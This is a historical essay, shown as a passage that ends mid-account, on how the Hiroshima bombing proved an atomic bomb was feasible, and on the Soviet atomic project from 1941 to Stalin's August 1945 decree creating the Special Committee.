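# Hiroshima as Proof That an Atomic Bomb Could Be Built, and the Soviet Crash Program That Followed

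## What a working bomb told other countries

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan. The bomb killed about 80,000 people at once, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, and the American public learned of the weapon from a White House press release. The destroyed city and the official explanation gave other governments proof that an atomic bomb could be built. On 20 August Joseph Stalin put all Soviet atomic work under a Special Committee, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

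A familiar explanation for that speed is that Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the American bomb, passed its designs to Moscow. Another is that the chief secret of the bomb was that it was possible, and that the United States itself gave this secret away. On this view, public evidence that a bomb could be built helped the Soviet Union more than any information on how to build one.

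### Fission and the industry behind it

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, it splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If more than one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the result is a chain reaction in which the number of fissions grows each round. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein’s Interview* (2013), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, gave a sense of the scale. One fission releases about enough energy to move a speck of dust. After some eighty doublings, the count passes 10<sup>24</sup> and the energy comes to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT.

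In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain one under given conditions.

The wartime project used two materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs in nature in usable form. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and differs in mass by little more than one per cent. Isotope separation plants must use that small difference repeatedly until the uranium-235 is concentrated enough for a bomb. Plutonium is made in a reactor, where a controlled chain reaction in uranium releases neutrons. Some uranium-238 nuclei absorb these neutrons and turn into neptunium and then, within days, into plutonium. Chemists must then extract the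 plutonium, a little at a time, from highly radioactive fuel.

The bombs contained little fissile material. Wellerstein gave about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and about 6 kilograms (thirteen pounds) of plutonium for the one dropped on Nagasaki three days later. To produce this material, the United States built huge separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, where the Columbia River supplied cooling water. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, describes it as "as much a triumph of engineering as of science". A country fully convinced that a bomb could be built would still have had to find uranium and build similar plants and reactors.

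### Early statements of the thesis

The idea that demonstrating the bomb would itself give something away predates Hiroshima. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the Manhattan Project's research centres, completed a secret report on the politics of the bomb, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They warned that without an international agreement a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration".

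The Franck Report based its advice on the prospects for international control of nuclear weapons. If the US government thought control achievable, the report favored demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, over a surprise attack on Japan. If the government thought control unlikely, the report questioned whether even a demonstration was wise, because without one other countries would enter the arms race only reluctantly, by guesswork and "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'".

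Franck and colleagues came close to the modern thesis but claimed less for it than later writers have. They also wrote that Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power in 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the United States tried to hide. They hoped only that silence would delay the start of an arms race. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years after a demonstration to overcome the American lead, and eight or ten to draw even, while the United States needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so every year of delay counted. They conceded that silence also had risks, since leaks might start the race anyway and the discovery of a secret program would arouse distrust.

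The scientists who advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the Secretary of War on the bomb, took the opposite view and focused on the war with Japan. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, the physicists Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". On 21 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

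About three months after Hiroshima, Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the Metallurgical Laboratory's chemistry division, described these debates in the University of Chicago Magazine. One proposal had been not to explode a bomb, even as an experiment, so that other countries would think the project had failed and not try it themselves. Hogness called this impractical because the secret would have gotten out, officials had to account for two billion dollars, and many Americans might have died as a result. But he agreed that the attack had revealed the greatest secret, that the bomb worked, and that every power on earth now knew "it can be done and must be done".

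Hogness also wrote that the United States could give another country all its basic science on fission and conceivably not speed up that country's bomb by a single day, because the bottleneck would be industry and technical skill. This point applies equally to the Soviet case. The factories lay on the critical path, the chain of tasks whose total length sets a project's earliest finishing date, and scientific information that saves time elsewhere does not shorten that chain. Proof that a bomb can be built can still help by leading a government to order the factories sooner.

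Officers also regretted the disclosure, though not always for this reason. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* quotes Fleet Admiral William Halsey asking, "Why reveal a weapon like that to the world when it wasn't necessary?" He objected mainly that Japan had already lost. He saw that using the weapon meant revealing it, but he did not explain in this remark how a rival would benefit.

The best-known version comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared research with codebreaking in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). The most valuable thing a codebreaker can know is that the message is not gibberish, because people who want to waste a codebreaker's time mix in meaningless strings of characters. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works on it with a changed attitude and is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".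 Wiener concluded in the revised edition that the only secret about the bomb the United States might have kept was that it was possible. Scientific ability and laboratories were so widespread that others would need only a few years to develop the bomb more or less independently.

The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a measurement, and it describes a scientist working on a problem. Much of the work on the bomb was of other kinds, such as construction, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants in the Urals after learning that Hanford had succeeded. Wiener, Hogness and the Chicago committee also had no evidence from inside the Soviet project. They inferred the effect of a demonstration from what they knew of scientists and governments.

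### Five things a rival may lack

The phrase "the secret of the bomb" lumps together several kinds of missing knowledge and a lack of resources. A country without a bomb in the summer of 1945 might have lacked any of the following.

| What a rival may lack | In the case of the bomb | What the explosion at Hiroshima supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that it is possible | Confidence that a fission weapon will really explode | Nearly all of it |
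| Belief that it is worth the cost | A government's willingness to take people, money and materials from other uses | A great deal |
| Knowledge of which route works | Whether to separate uranium-235 or breed plutonium, and by which process | Very little |
| Method detail | Measurements, recipes, designs | Almost none |
| Physical means | Uranium ore, plants, trained staff | None |

The Smyth Report, an official American account of the project published within a week of the attack, gave outsiders more information about the possible routes to a bomb. No publication could supply the uranium or the industrial plants, and American forecasters disagreed about how soon the Soviet Union would have them. Most scientists in 1945 expected a Soviet bomb in three to five years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview, whereas General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan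 Project, expected one in ten to twenty. Groves respected Soviet science but doubted that Soviet industry could run plants of the necessary size, and he had secretly tried to buy up the world's uranium.

The two beliefs at the top of the table are hard to separate. Suppose a government starts a large project when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success, *V* is the value it puts on having the bomb, and *C* is the cost. If it puts the chance at one in ten, it will go ahead only if it values the bomb at more than ten times the cost. Hiroshima raised *p* towards one, at least for a country that thought it could match American industry. It also raised *V*, since one bomb had destroyed a city. So when a government then launches a crash program, a project given priority for people, money and materials to save time, we can't tell from that decision alone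 whether the change in *p* or the change in *V* led to it.

Hiroshima also made the bomb a threat to other countries, because only one state had the weapon and it had shown that it would use it. The report of the July test had changed President Truman's mood even before Hiroshima, when it reached him at the Potsdam Conference with Stalin and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Truman was "tremendously pepped up", and Churchill now understood why Truman had been so forceful with Stalin the day before, above all in opposing Soviet designs on Eastern Europe and Germany. Stalin therefore had a reason to want a bomb quickly that had little to do with doubts about the physics.

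The island demonstration would have given foreign observers the same proof that the bomb worked and much the same idea of its power, but with less of a threat. Franck and colleagues wanted it because they feared that a sudden attack on a city would shock the Soviet Union and ruin the chance of an agreement. The demonstration never took place, so the proof and the threat reached Moscow together.

### Who gains from a disclosure

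The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called such effects information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines them as risks arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, and corresponds to method detail. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, which may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. Bostrom counted proof of feasibility as an idea hazard and used the nuclear bomb as his example, because sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed in copying it.

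An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent possibility, even if the facts are already public. Fission was in the open literature before the war, but Hiroshima drew attention to it. Concealment can also draw notice, because an adversary who discovers it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. The American chemist Irving Langmuir thought this had happened in June 1945, when the military refused to let American and British atomic scientists attend a meeting in Moscow. He said the refusal should have tipped the Russians off. TIME's *The Atomic Age* questioned this, citing signs that the news of the bomb had surprised them.

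Bostrom's signaling hazard concerns what an act reveals about the person or state behind it. His examples are domestic, such as giving alms to look generous, but the definition also covers a state that shows it is able and willing to destroy a city. An enemy hazard is any case in which information makes an enemy stronger, whichever of these channels it travels through. Bostrom catalogued the hazards but left open how common or serious each one is, so his typology cannot be used to judge how much the demonstration mattered in 1945.

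How much a disclosure matters depends on who receives it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when published research helps people who want to misuse it. Two of the factors they identified also apply to the bomb. The first is counterfactual possession, which is whether the recipient would have obtained the knowledge anyway, for instance by discovering it. The second is the capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge. Both tend to rise with a recipient's ability, but the first reduces the effect of a disclosure and the second increases it. Disclosure therefore makes the most difference to recipients of intermediate ability, who can apply an idea but not find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone."

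A recipient's gain from disclosure is roughly *a* × (1 − *d*), where *a* is the chance that it can apply the knowledge and *d* is the chance that it would have found the knowledge unaided in the same period. With invented numbers, a weak recipient (*a* = 0.05, *d* = 0) gains 0.05, a middling one (*a* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2) gains 0.64, and a strong one (*a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.9) gains 0.095. The range of recipients who gain most also depends on the kind of knowledge. It extends to very able recipients if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and to the least able if a tool needs almost no skill to use.

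Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publications, and a demonstration is like a publication that reports only one fact, that the bomb works. Their argument still helps to place the Soviet Union if we separate what its physicists knew from what its officials knew. Soviet physicists understood fission well and might well have satisfied themselves in time that a bomb would work. The officials who controlled the steel, the labour and the budget could not check the physics and had to decide whether to believe it. For them, *d* may have been low and *a* very high. If the thesis is right, the demonstration probably influenced the officials more than the physicists.

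Testing this requires cases in which rivals knew that a bomb worked but not how to build one, or the reverse. Soviet spies delivered details of the method before August 1945, when nobody had yet shown that a bomb would explode. The German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, a country house in England, heard the news of Hiroshima but had no American designs. From August 1945 the Soviet project had both the proof and the details. The hydrogen bomb is a second nuclear case, and more recent cases involve companies that showed what an AI model could do but withheld some or all of the method. In each case it matters what rivals already knew, what the demonstration added, what stayed secret and what determined how quickly rivals could catch up.

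If proof that a bomb can be built is harder to get than the details of how to build one, rivals with good designs but no proof should hesitate and keep their projects small, while rivals that have seen the proof should commit quickly and finish not much later than those that also have the designs. If the details are harder to get, proof alone should lead to a lot of activity and long delays.

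## The Soviet project before Hiroshima, 1941 to July 1945

Soviet spies began sending Moscow information on how to build an atomic bomb in the autumn of 1941, but the Soviet project was still small in July 1945. Disbelief may explain this, but the country was also fighting a German invasion and had almost no uranium.

### What Soviet physicists could work out alone

Most of the project's leading scientists came from Leningrad, many from Abram Ioffe's Physico-Technical Institute. Ioffe opened a nuclear physics department there in December 1932, and within a year Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the bomb project, was running it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) describes a community with close ties abroad. Foreign physicists came to its first nuclear conference in 1933, and Yulii Khariton, the future chief designer of the bomb, had spent two years at the Cavendish Laboratory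 in Cambridge.

Opinions differ on how good Soviet nuclear physics was. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, rank it with the best in the world, but they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books calls it "not very strong". News of Western discoveries arrived late, and the first Soviet cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, did not run normally until the end of 1940.

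Theorists depended less on equipment. In 1941, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich wrote a paper calculating that the critical mass for a bomb would be about 10 kilograms, but they could not publish it because of the war. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, described the paper in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). It built on a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same theory in a secret 1940 memorandum and arrived at about 600 grams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, which gives the modern value for pure uranium-235 as about 46 kilograms. The Soviet figure was therefore too low by a factor of between four and five, and the Frisch-Peierls figure by a factor of more than seventy. Both still supported the important conclusion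 that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium-235, not tons.

The idea of a Soviet bomb had also gone to the military leadership. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) argued that a chain reaction was possible in uranium-235 and that the country should organize work on military uses. Four months later Germany invaded, and nuclear research nearly stopped. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines.

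### The MAUD report in Moscow

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee, a group of six physicists, to check its argument. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb was possible with twenty-five pounds (about 11 kilograms) of highly enriched uranium. They proposed a method of separating the isotopes and estimated that a bomb would take about two to three years. Because of this report, Churchill decided that Britain would build one. In October President Roosevelt heard the findings and told his advisers to explore the matter.

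The report reached Moscow the same month. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents later known as the Cambridge Five. The historian John Earl Haynes explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017) that Cairncross saw the papers that came to Lord Hankey's office because he was private secretary to Hankey, whose committee supervised the British atomic program.

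Soviet officials did nothing with the material from their London spies. Holloway gave two reasons. The German army was driving towards Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not help to stop it. Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material seemed too good. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a letter in which a KGB officer said Beria thought that the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union "into huge expenditures of resources and effort on work which had no future".

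Beria was in the position of Wiener's codebreaker, who cannot be sure that the message means anything. More technical detail would not have helped him much, since anyone trying to waste Soviet resources would also have sent convincing detail, though a destroyed city would be much harder to fake. A report should have raised his estimate of the chance of success, *p* in the earlier formula, only to the extent that it was more likely to arrive if the bomb was possible than if the report was a deception. If he thought it about equally likely to arrive in either case, he had no reason to change *p*, however many reports came in.

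But London and Washington acted on the same report without having seen an explosion. Their leaders received it from scientists they trusted, and no enemy army was approaching either capital. The Manhattan Project was also a crash program, and it began before anyone had proved that a bomb could be built. A demonstration is therefore one way to convince a government, and it matters most where officials distrust both their spies and their scientists.

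Kovalchuk and colleagues judge Beria more favorably, writing that he treated the intelligence with the utmost care. They point to a paper on the military use of atomic energy that he prepared for Stalin in autumn 1942. A Presidential Library catalogue entry dates Beria's report to 6 October, about a year after the MAUD report arrived and eight days after Stalin ordered new research.

### Flerov's letter and the order of September 1942

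One warning came from Georgy Flerov, who had discovered in 1940, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron to set them off. In early 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had vanished from recent foreign journals, and he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research.

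This is a clearer example of concealment drawing attention than Langmuir's guess about the Moscow meeting, because Flerov wrote down his inference at the time. Still, he could infer from the missing articles only that others thought the subject worth hiding, not whether a bomb would explode or how to make one. Flerov had already failed to persuade his colleagues and several officials, and The New York Review of Books doubts whether the letter alone would have changed anything. Stalin also had the British material by then, and intelligence on German atomic work had reached him by another route. Officials consulted several scientists without telling them about any of it.

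On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order that Ioffe had drafted. Histories often date the Soviet bomb project from this order, but it committed the government to little more than finding out whether a bomb could work. Its text, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), required the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The Academy was also to set up a special laboratory and separate enough uranium-235 for physical research. A factory in Kazan was to build a laboratory centrifuge for separating isotopes.

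Even this work went slowly. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of Secretariat of Council of People’s Commissars of USSR* (1943) describes the progress made by February. The laboratory existed under Kurchatov, but the first separation apparatus was still a draft design, the centrifuge plans had reached the factory nearly two months late, and nobody had produced the uranium-235. Two lathes had not arrived because the Academy had not sent in its request for them.

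### Kurchatov reads the stolen papers

The government had considered better-known scientists for the post. Ioffe thought he was too old. Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw the project at the time, later said Pyotr Kapitsa had replied that the atomic bomb belonged to the future and not to this war. Kurchatov himself doubted whether anyone could assemble the people and materials in wartime, and whether it was right to try. In February 1943, a second order confirmed him in the post and moved the deadline for the feasibility report to July.

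He had first seen the intelligence in the autumn of 1942, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. According to Holloway, he judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. On 27 November he recommended to Molotov that the government expand the work and set up a special committee to manage it, under Molotov and with Ioffe, Kapitsa and the chemist Nikolai Semenov as members. Stalin did not create such a committee until August 1945.

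Kurchatov later wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official responsible for the project, that espionage had allowed his laboratory "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He could not tell his colleagues where the information came from. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he suggested promising lines of research at seminars and let his colleagues investigate them independently. Some colleagues credited him with remarkable intuition.

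By then Kurchatov had little doubt. The intelligence had given him a good deal of the method, and he understood the physics well enough to judge its quality. But he could not order a mine or a factory himself, and the government ordered far less than he requested. His institute, now called Laboratory No. 2, had started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments. In July 1943 he asked to accumulate 100 tons of uranium over the next two years. In April 1944 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered a pilot plant to produce 500 kilograms of uranium metal that year.

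In September 1944, after a month with some 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov complained directly to Beria. *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1944), the archive's abridged translation, contrasts a foreign effort on a scale new to science with a Soviet situation that "remains completely unsatisfactory". In the fuller text printed by Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov explains that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, that the work had no unified leadership, and that the organizations involved underestimated the problem's importance.

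On 3 December the State Defence Committee transferred oversight of the project from Molotov to Beria. The project's management changed more than its scale, but work then moved faster. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote a former Soviet atomic minister who called that month a turning point.

### What the spies had delivered by July 1945

For two years after the MAUD report, most of the useful intelligence came from Britain. Soviet officers in the United States approached one American scientist after another and usually failed. They did better in 1944, mainly because of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and secret communist who had arrived with the British delegation. In February he began passing on research from Columbia University, including work on separating uranium isotopes.

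Fuchs then moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and Soviet intelligence lost contact with him for several months. His later reports dealt with plutonium, whose properties Soviet physicists had been unable to measure because they lacked samples. They learned from him that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously at a high rate. The plutonium bomb therefore needed implosion, in which conventional explosives compress the core. In June 1945 Fuchs described this bomb in detail, and Soviet designers later copied it.

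Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, volunteered as a source in October 1944. He too worked on the plutonium bomb, in a junior position. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made models for the implosion device, had joined them by the end of the year. Haynes thought the combination ideal for an intelligence service worried about exaggeration or planted material, since it could compare a senior scientist's account with those of a junior one and a machinist. These sources came late, but their independence was a reasonable answer to Beria's old suspicion.

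For most of the war, Moscow had evidence that a bomb was feasible, descriptions of possible ways to build one and some scientific data. It had a full description of a bomb for only about two months before Hiroshima. Khariton saw the stolen sketches in the summer of 1945, according to The Independent. It is therefore impossible to know from the Soviet case how Stalin would have treated a complete design that had been in Moscow for two years with no explosion to confirm it.

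Agents had also reported that the Americans would test a plutonium device on 10 July, with an expected yield equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book, Fuchs also reported that the United States meant to use the bomb against Japan if the test succeeded. But Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that the Soviets knew of such a plan.

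### Why the project stayed small

Laboratory No. 2 had 100 staff in 1944, including support workers. Holloway estimated that the whole Soviet project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, similar to an estimate he had seen for the German project. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked Stalin for about 400 more staff, including support workers, for Kurchatov's laboratory. The State Defence Committee ordered more uranium mining and processing that month, so the first industrial steps came before Hiroshima, but most of the work was still laboratory research.

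The demands of the war account for much of this. In October 1941 no sensible government in Moscow's position would have moved steel and engineers to a weapon it could not have before 1944. Recruitment stayed difficult for years afterwards. In April 1943 Kurchatov asked for one physicist, Veniamin Kelman, to be released from the army, which let him go only in December 1945 (Kurchatov 1943). The war is a weaker explanation for the last months. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and that month the project's leaders asked for 400 people. But the Soviet Union was then moving half a million troops east to fight Japan, and three months was a short time for a devastated country to reorganize.

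The lack of uranium was an equally real constraint. Kurchatov reported in early 1944 that his laboratory had finished its theoretical research and could not begin practical work without uranium, a problem that more physicists would not have solved. But the shortage was partly a result of the project's low priority. The government had not seriously prospected for ore, although Kurchatov had asked for more exploration in 1943, and it had not developed the deposits it knew of in Central Asia. As late as August 1945, it did not know where the uranium for a large program would come from. A government convinced that it needed a bomb would have started looking earlier, as the United States had.

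The remaining explanation is disbelief, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The KGB officer's letter reports Beria's thoughts rather than quoting anything he wrote. Kurchatov's complaint that others underestimated the problem also suggests disbelief, but he had an interest in saying so. However, Beria took over the project in December 1944 and supported its expansion the following spring, which he would hardly have done if he still thought it was a trick. The size of the May request is also ambiguous, since Kurchatov and Beria may have asked for what they expected to get.

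Soviet leaders could also have believed that a bomb could be built but underestimated its value. Carnegie Quarterly argues that Stalin, Beria and Molotov were well informed about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but did not understand the role the bomb would soon play in international relations. In the earlier formula, their mistake would then lie more in *V*, the value of having a bomb, than in *p*. The reported yield of 5,000 tons fits this explanation, because the actual weapon was several times as powerful. This explanation seems the most plausible for the spring and early summer of 1945, when the German war was over, three sources at Los Alamos were reporting, and the project's leaders were still asking for a few hundred more people.

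## Hiroshima and the creation of the Special Committee, August 1945

Soviet intelligence expected the American test. At the end of February 1945, a review of intelligence from abroad concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible in practice and that the first test was two or three months away. Pikalova and Pikalov (2025), in *The Nuclear Factor in Soviet-American Relations*, call this forecast highly accurate, but that is generous because the test came four and a half months later. On 10 July, the head of the security service wrote to Beria that several reliable agents expected the test that day (NKGB, *Letter from the USSR People’s Commissar for State Security*, 1945).

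The American test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July. The next day Truman, Churchill and Stalin opened their conference at Potsdam, outside Berlin. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway thought that Stalin had probably received the warning just before he travelled there. Holloway knew of no good evidence for when Stalin learned that the test had worked.

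### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Truman's advisers disagreed over whether to tell Stalin about the bomb. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Secretary of State James Byrnes at first wanted to tell him nothing. Secretary of War Henry Stimson feared that using the bomb without telling Stalin first would damage relations with an ally. The news of the Trinity test settled the matter, because Truman and Churchill now thought that telling Stalin might help them in the negotiations. Pikalova and Pikalov recount that British and American officials had already discussed what to do if Stalin asked for details. Truman could say that he was not ready to take the subject further.

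On the evening of 24 July, during a break, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin asked no questions about it. The U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation reports that no official record has been found and prints four recollections. Holloway and Gordin supply others.

| Witness | How the witness knew | Stalin's reaction |
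|---|---|---|
| Truman | Spoke to Stalin | Glad to hear it, and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan |
| Byrnes | Heard about it from Truman | Glad to hear it, and hoped the Americans would use it |
| Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff | Heard about it from Truman | No special interest, but hoped they would use it effectively |
| Churchill | Watched from about five yards away | Seemed delighted; Truman told him that Stalin had asked no question |
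| Anthony Eden, British foreign secretary | Stood nearby | Said only "Thank you" |
| Vladimir Pavlov, Soviet interpreter | Translated for Stalin | Nodded and said nothing |
| Molotov | Claimed to have been there, though nobody else saw him | Reacted very calmly |

All three American accounts of Stalin's reply come from Truman, because Byrnes and Leahy heard about it from him. Pavlov, the only other participant to describe the reply, contradicts Truman. Pikalova and Pikalov suspect that Truman put the words about Japan in quotation marks in his memoirs to share the moral responsibility with Stalin. But Byrnes had published much the same reply in 1947, eight years before those memoirs, so Truman did not invent it for the book.

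Molotov wrote that Truman never used the word "atomic" when he spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, but that the Soviet side understood him at once. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who thought Truman was attempting blackmail, recalled Stalin telling Molotov that evening that they must talk to Kurchatov about speeding up the work. Holloway found similar remarks in the memoirs of Molotov and of Andrei Gromyko, another member of the delegation. The New York Review of Books also mentions a Russian historian who was a very junior official at Potsdam and claimed to have overheard Stalin sending such an order. Its reviewer gives the story little weight because the historian's own book contains serious errors.

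All these people recalled the conversation after the Soviet Union had built its bomb, and it suited them to remember Stalin as prompt and clear-sighted. If they remembered correctly, Truman's remark was enough to make Stalin want a faster project. But Stalin did not bring forward his attack on Japan after the conversation, as he might have if he had expected the new weapon to end the war within weeks, and he did not reorganize the atomic project until after Hiroshima. That delay is only weak evidence that he needed to see the bomb used, because Hiroshima came thirteen days after the conversation and he spent most of that time in Germany.

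### The news in Moscow

Truman (1945) announced in *Statement by the President of the United States* that the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT, that such bombs were in production, and that more powerful ones were on the way. Soviet agents had reported an expected yield of 5,000 tons for the plutonium bomb. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, gives later estimates of about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb and 21,000 for the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki, about four times the yield the agents had reported. According to Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*, Soviet leaders had long known about the American project but had not fully understood the scale of the weapon, and the bombings shocked them.

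The Soviet public learned much less. On 7 August, the newspaper Izvestia ran a short item about Truman's statement. Pravda followed a day later at the foot of its last page, after a report on a rally in New York for a visiting Soviet trade union delegation.

Molotov met Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, on 7 August and told him that Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to. Harriman noticed something like a smirk. He later decided that the bomb had been no secret in Moscow and that the only surprise, if any, was the success of the test. Holloway, however, thinks the attack itself came as a shock.

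Stalin's first known response to Hiroshima was to bring forward the Soviet attack on Japan, planned for 10 August, by forty-eight hours. At Yalta in February, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights over ports and railways in Manchuria if he joined the war, and he feared that Japan would surrender first. Robert Meiklejohn, an assistant to Harriman, wrote in his diary that nobody at the embassy doubted that the bomb had hastened the Soviet declaration of war. Within two days, the bomb had put Stalin's promised gains at risk, although no American had used it to threaten him or mentioned it in a negotiation.

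The best record of what Stalin said that week is the American minute of his talk with Harriman on the evening of 8 August, printed in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*. Stalin said the bomb might give the Japanese a pretext to replace their government with one able to surrender. He said his scientists called the problem very difficult and had tried to solve it without success. He thought the British had made no progress either, and he agreed that the secret would have to be well kept. Harriman volunteered that the work had required enormous installations and cost more than two billion dollars.

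Stalin had good reason to play down his own project to an American ambassador, so his remarks about Soviet failure are poor evidence of what he believed. His comment that Hitler would never have surrendered if the Germans had found the answer is more useful, because he gained nothing obvious by making it. It suggests that he already saw the bomb as a weapon that could change the outcome of a war.

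Histories more often quote a different remark, that Hiroshima had "shaken the whole world" and destroyed the balance. *Hiroshima and the Cold War*, a page of sources for history students, takes it from Priscilla McMillan's New York Times review of Holloway's book. McMillan wrote only that Stalin "is said to have told Kurchatov" this. Later retellings leave out the qualification and add that he said it at a meeting with Beria and the scientists at his country house the day after the attack. None of these versions cites a record made at the time. The words fit what Stalin did over the next two weeks, which makes them plausible but would also have made them easy to invent. If he did say them, he was talking about the balance of power between states, so they are not evidence of whether he had doubted that a bomb would work.

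### Decree GKO-9887

Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Five days later Stalin signed a thirteen-point decree, No. GKO-9887, by which the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) reorganized all atomic work.

The decree's first point created the Special Committee and named its nine members. Beria was chairman. Georgy Malenkov was one of the most senior party officials, Nikolai Voznesensky ran Gosplan, the state planning agency, and Boris Vannikov ran the munitions industry. Avraamy Zavenyagin, Vasily Makhnev and Pervukhin had experience in administration and industry. Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only scientists. Kurchatov had wanted such a committee since 1942, and he now served alongside officials who could order a factory built, to whom he had previously written memoranda.

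Point 2 of the decree set the committee's remit, from research and prospecting for uranium to building plants and producing an atomic bomb. Unlike the order of September 1942, the decree did not call for a study of whether a bomb was possible. This omission is the clearest documentary evidence that Soviet policy treated feasibility as proven, though it does not show whether Hiroshima had settled the question or the leadership had stopped asking it some months earlier. Point 2 also provided for uranium mining abroad, naming Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, because the Soviet Union had not found enough uranium at home.

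Point 3 created a Technical Council under Vannikov to examine research plans and plant designs before they went to the Special Committee. Eight of its eleven members were scientists, including Ioffe, Khariton and the physicist Abram Alikhanov, its secretary. The council gave Beria and Malenkov a panel of specialists who could judge reactor designs, which the two men could not do themselves. By 8 October it was recommending a new institute, Laboratory No. 3, where Alikhanov would work on a heavy-water reactor.

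Point 4 set up the First Chief Directorate ("First Main Directorate" in the translation) to run the institutes and factories for the Special Committee. Point 5 required a work plan for Stalin's approval. The project had once had to wait for two lathes, but under point 6 the Special Committee could issue directives that other government agencies had to carry out. When it needed a government decision, it went straight to Stalin.

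Points 7 to 9 of the decree covered funding. Gosplan ordinarily decided what an agency could have, but the Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate required. Gosplan had to enter these amounts under the heading "Special Expenditures" of the State Defense Committee, and the decree set no limit on them. Gosplan also had to create a department solely for the project under Nikolai Borisov, one of its deputy chairmen, whom the decree relieved of his other duties. The State Bank would finance construction, and the Directorate's institutes and factories did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities.

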